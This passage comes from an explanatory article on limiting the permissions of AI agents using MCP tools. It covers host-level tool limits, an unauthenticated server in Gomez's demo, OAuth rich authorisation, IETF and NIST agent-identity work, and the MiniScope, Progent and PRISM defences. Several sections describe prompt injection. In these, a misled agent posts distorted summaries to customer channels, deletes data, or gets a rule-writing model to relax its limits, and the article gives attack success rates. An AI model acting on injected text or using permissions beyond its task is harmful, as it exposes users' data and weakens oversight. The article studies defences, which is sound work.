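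The step from 8 tools to 2 is less certain, because Anthropic doesn't specify whether Claude refuses tools that the declaration omits. If it does, the board can use only 2 tools. If it doesn't, the board's current code still uses only 2, but a mistake or an update could make it use the other 6.

Even two tools may allow more than an app needs. Say Ben can post in 60 channels, including one for company announcements and one that customers can read. If the "post message" tool works in all of them, the board can post in all of them too, though it needs only one. It can also post any text, so if a customer's bug report distorts a summary, the board could post that summary where other customers can read it, using a tool that the token, the administrator and the declaration all allow.

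Zhu and colleagues describe the same problem in Slack, where the standard permission to send messages usually covers everyone in the workspace. A program that checked the recipient in each call could restrict an agent to one channel or person. They left this check out of their system's basic design because people asked to approve every recipient might start approving everything without reading.

### Where a limit is enforced

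A demonstration Gomez built for a conference showed him how much it matters where permissions are enforced. In Copilot Studio, a coordinating agent passed work to sales, finance and inventory agents. All three used the same MCP server, which Gomez had written with eight tools. The sales agent had four of these tools, and the finance and inventory agents had two each.

Copilot Studio enforced this division. The finance agent couldn't look up stock levels, even under prompt injection, because that tool wasn't on its list. In a post titled "Scoped for the Agent, Open to the URL", Gomez reports finding no matching check on the server. The server had no authentication, so while it was online, anyone with its address could have used all eight tools.

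Gomez blames his own setup, not Copilot Studio, which worked as documented. He suggests asking "who enforces this when the caller is not the agent?" about any tool limit. His example doesn't show how often companies make the same mistake with real data, though Zhou and colleagues found many other public MCP servers without authentication.

He recommends moving the limits to the server with Microsoft's SQL MCP Server, which can restrict access to particular tables and fields. Those rules apply whichever tool makes the request. They are necessary because the server's tools are generic. Without them, permission to use "read records" would let an agent read every table the server exposes.

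Ben's tracker is better protected than Gomez's demonstration because its server checks his token and returns only his 40 issues to any program that presents the token. But if the company's Claude administrator blocks the "delete issue" tool, Ben may still be able to delete issues on the tracker's website, or through ChatGPT if he has connected it with the necessary scope. The block also wouldn't affect a thief who used a copy of his token outside Claude. To stop Ben from deleting issues at all, the company has to remove that permission in the tracker.

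Limits set in the host are still useful because they stop a misled model from calling a blocked tool, and because only the host can distinguish Ana's board from Ben's conversations.

Gomez's arrangement also resembles the defaults in software for building agents. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several agent frameworks and found that they let developers choose an agent's tools but didn't check by default whether each call was authorised.

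### Standards for more precise permissions

OAuth already has a way to express "post only in the release channel". RFC 9396, on rich authorisation requests, has been a proposed standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) since 2023. Instead of requesting a scope such as "messages:write", a client can send a structured description of what it wants to do. For the release board, it might look like this, with invented names:

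```
"authorization_details": [
  {"type": "chat_message",
   "locations": ["https://mcp.chat.example"],
   "actions": ["post"],
   "identifier": "release-channel"}
]
```

The `type` field determines how the authorisation server interprets the other fields, which here name the service, the action and the channel. The authorisation server can show these details to Ben and, if he agrees, attach them to the token. The chat service then checks each call against these details and rejects a post to any other channel. The same method can describe a payment by its amount and recipient.

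The chat company would have to define and enforce the `chat_message` type, while MCP's own rules for requesting permission are written around scopes. Shared applications add another difficulty, because Claude uses Ben's token for its whole connection to the chat service. Limiting that token to the release channel would also stop Claude from posting anywhere else for him. The board would need its own token, and the authorisation server would need a way to identify the board.

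#### Drafts on delegation to agents

Several drafts submitted to the IETF deal with identifying an agent and passing a person's authority to it, but none of the four described here is a standard. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless somebody updates or replaces it.

*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025) comes closest to what Ana's board needs. It proposed that a client name the particular agent when it asks for a user's consent, and that the agent prove its identity before receiving a token. Ben could then have approved the agent itself instead of only the product that runs it. The draft was last revised in August 2025 and expired on 26 February 2026, and the IETF lists it as no longer active.

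*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026) explains how to apply existing standards to agents without defining a new protocol. It is an individual submission from 2 March 2026. The July version, by Kasselman and colleagues, covers agents that use a person's authority and agents that have their own. That version expires on 7 January 2027.

The other two drafts combine existing parts of OAuth. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026), dated 6 July, adds evidence of what the user consented to and rules for passing authority through several agents. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) uses token exchange to reduce an agent's authority and ties each token to the program that received it, so a copied token is useless on its own. Kumar's draft is dated 30 August and expires on 3 March 2027.

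All four drafts concern AI agents, and Ana's board may not count as one if it calls no model. A host could perhaps treat the board as an agent for these purposes, but the drafts' summaries don't mention applications like it.

#### NIST's work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), consists mostly of questions. One is whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or last only for a task. For the release board, that is roughly the choice between approving the board permanently and approving one use of it. Others are about how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys.

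NIST (2026) released the paper on 5 February and invited comments until 2 April. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The listing describes a demonstration project as planned. By June, NIST had published a summary of the comments and was accepting further feedback as it released new material (NIST, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*).

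### Systems that derive the limits

Somebody still has to decide what each task needs. Researchers have tried to automate this for agents, whose tasks change with every request.

#### MiniScope

MiniScope, a system by Zhu and colleagues, sits between an agent and the services it uses. It first reads a service's public documentation to find which operations each OAuth scope allows. A scope's name is an unreliable guide to what it allows. In Google Calendar, for example, a scope that sounds broader may allow fewer operations than one that sounds narrower.

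When a user makes a request, the process goes like this:

1. The agent submits a plan of the tool calls it wants to make.
2. MiniScope works out the smallest set of scopes that covers the plan.
3. If the agent lacks any of those scopes, the user can allow them once, for the session or always, or refuse.
4. MiniScope checks every call against the scopes that the user has granted, and forwards permitted calls with the user's real credentials, which the agent never sees.

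In step 2, MiniScope chooses the set of scopes *S* that minimises Σ *c(s)*, where *c(s)* is the number of operations that scope *s* allows. For each planned call, *S* must include at least one scope that allows it.

Suppose a plan has to list issues and read comments. One scope allows both, along with four other operations, so its weight is 6. Two narrower scopes, with weights of 2 and 3, each allow one of the planned calls. Their total weight is 5, so MiniScope chooses them. If the second narrow scope had a weight of 4 instead, the two options would tie at 6 even though they allow different operations. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their minimum is unique. If it isn't, "least privilege" may not identify a single set of permissions.

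Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests that a language model had written for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Notion. They also asked language models to choose the scopes. The commercial models chose the minimum set for 70–83% of requests and the open models for 20–34%. The models made mistakes most often on services with many overlapping scopes. MiniScope added 1–6% to the time a request took.

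The researchers simulated three months of Gmail use to estimate how many confirmation prompts users would get. Between 18% and 60% of requests needed a confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. One of these users, played by a language model, had to confirm a quarter as often as it would have if every operation needed separate approval. No real people took part, so the simulation can't show whether anyone would read the remaining prompts.

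The evaluation also didn't measure how often attacks succeed. If a misled agent with a read-only scope tried to delete an email, MiniScope would block it unless the user approved the wider permission. It wouldn't stop an agent with permission to send messages from sending one to the wrong person.

#### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose rules cover a tool's arguments as well as its name, so they can restrict who receives a message. For example, a rule might allow "post message" only if the channel is the release channel. The system blocks any call that no rule allows.

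A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request and may propose changes as the agent gathers information. If the agent looks up the release channel's name, for example, the model can restrict posting to that channel. However, injected text might cause the model to allow something harmful.

Progent therefore checks each proposed change with a solver, a conventional program that can compare two sets of rules exactly. Progent accepts a change automatically only if the new rules allow no calls that the current rules block. Any other change needs approval. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of changes would have allowed additional calls.

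On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues ran both tests with GPT-4o, now an old model, and approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, but an experimenter is likely to review rules more carefully than Ben would.

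In March 2026, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* criticised Progent for depending on correct rules and warned that malicious tool results might lead it to relax them. The May 2026 version of Progent sends expansions of permissions to a person or program for approval, which reduces that risk only if the approver refuses the bad ones. Progent also does not act on text unless it leads to a forbidden call, so a false summary could still go to the right channel.

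#### PRISM

*PRISM* (2026) assigns an agent a role before the agent starts work. It learns the roles from sequences of steps in earlier tasks, aiming to keep only the permissions that each kind of task needs. A separate model then picks a role for a new task based on the task's description.

PRISM's roles had 78.3% fewer permissions than full access, and agents completed 78.2% of their tasks. PRISM also reduced the "blast radius", a measure of how much an attacker could affect through the agent, from 100% with full access to 15.9%. A wrong choice of role could still matter a good deal, because the role is fixed before the agent sees the data it will work on.

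### The cost of narrow limits

Narrow limits can also stop people from doing legitimate work. If Ana's team moves its updates to a new channel, a board that can post only in the old channel won't be able to post in the new one until somebody changes the rule. The quickest fix is to allow every channel, and people may forget to narrow the permission again.

Measurements of how much these restrictions reduce task completion vary. The seven-point drop with CaMeL can be attributed fairly clearly to the defence, because the comparison system lacked only that. Shi and colleagues report that Progent kept task completion close to the unprotected level on both benchmarks, with small reductions for some models. PRISM's 78.2% is harder to interpret, since agents with full access would also have failed some tasks.

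Coarse limits can block more useful work and stop fewer attacks than precise ones. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a filter that removed whole tools before the agent started. With the filter, the agent completed fewer tasks and more attacks succeeded, because the filter could only block a tool entirely or allow every use of it. Similarly, blocking "Post message" would make Ana's button useless, while allowing every use of it would permit posts to all 60 channels.

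Fixed limits can also keep an agent from finishing a task. Progent completed more AgentDojo tasks when it could update its rules than when it kept the initial ones. In some tasks, the agent learns what it needs only partway through, such as when it reads an email asking it to post something in Slack. A release board that makes the same calls every time doesn't have this problem, so its rules could stay fixed until Ana publishes a version that needs something new.

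*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should measure wrongly refused calls, delays and the burden on users, as well as blocked attacks. None of the three systems has a published trial in which people use a shared application for several weeks. Such a trial could show how often colleagues run into a limit during ordinary work, and whether they then fix the rule or remove it.
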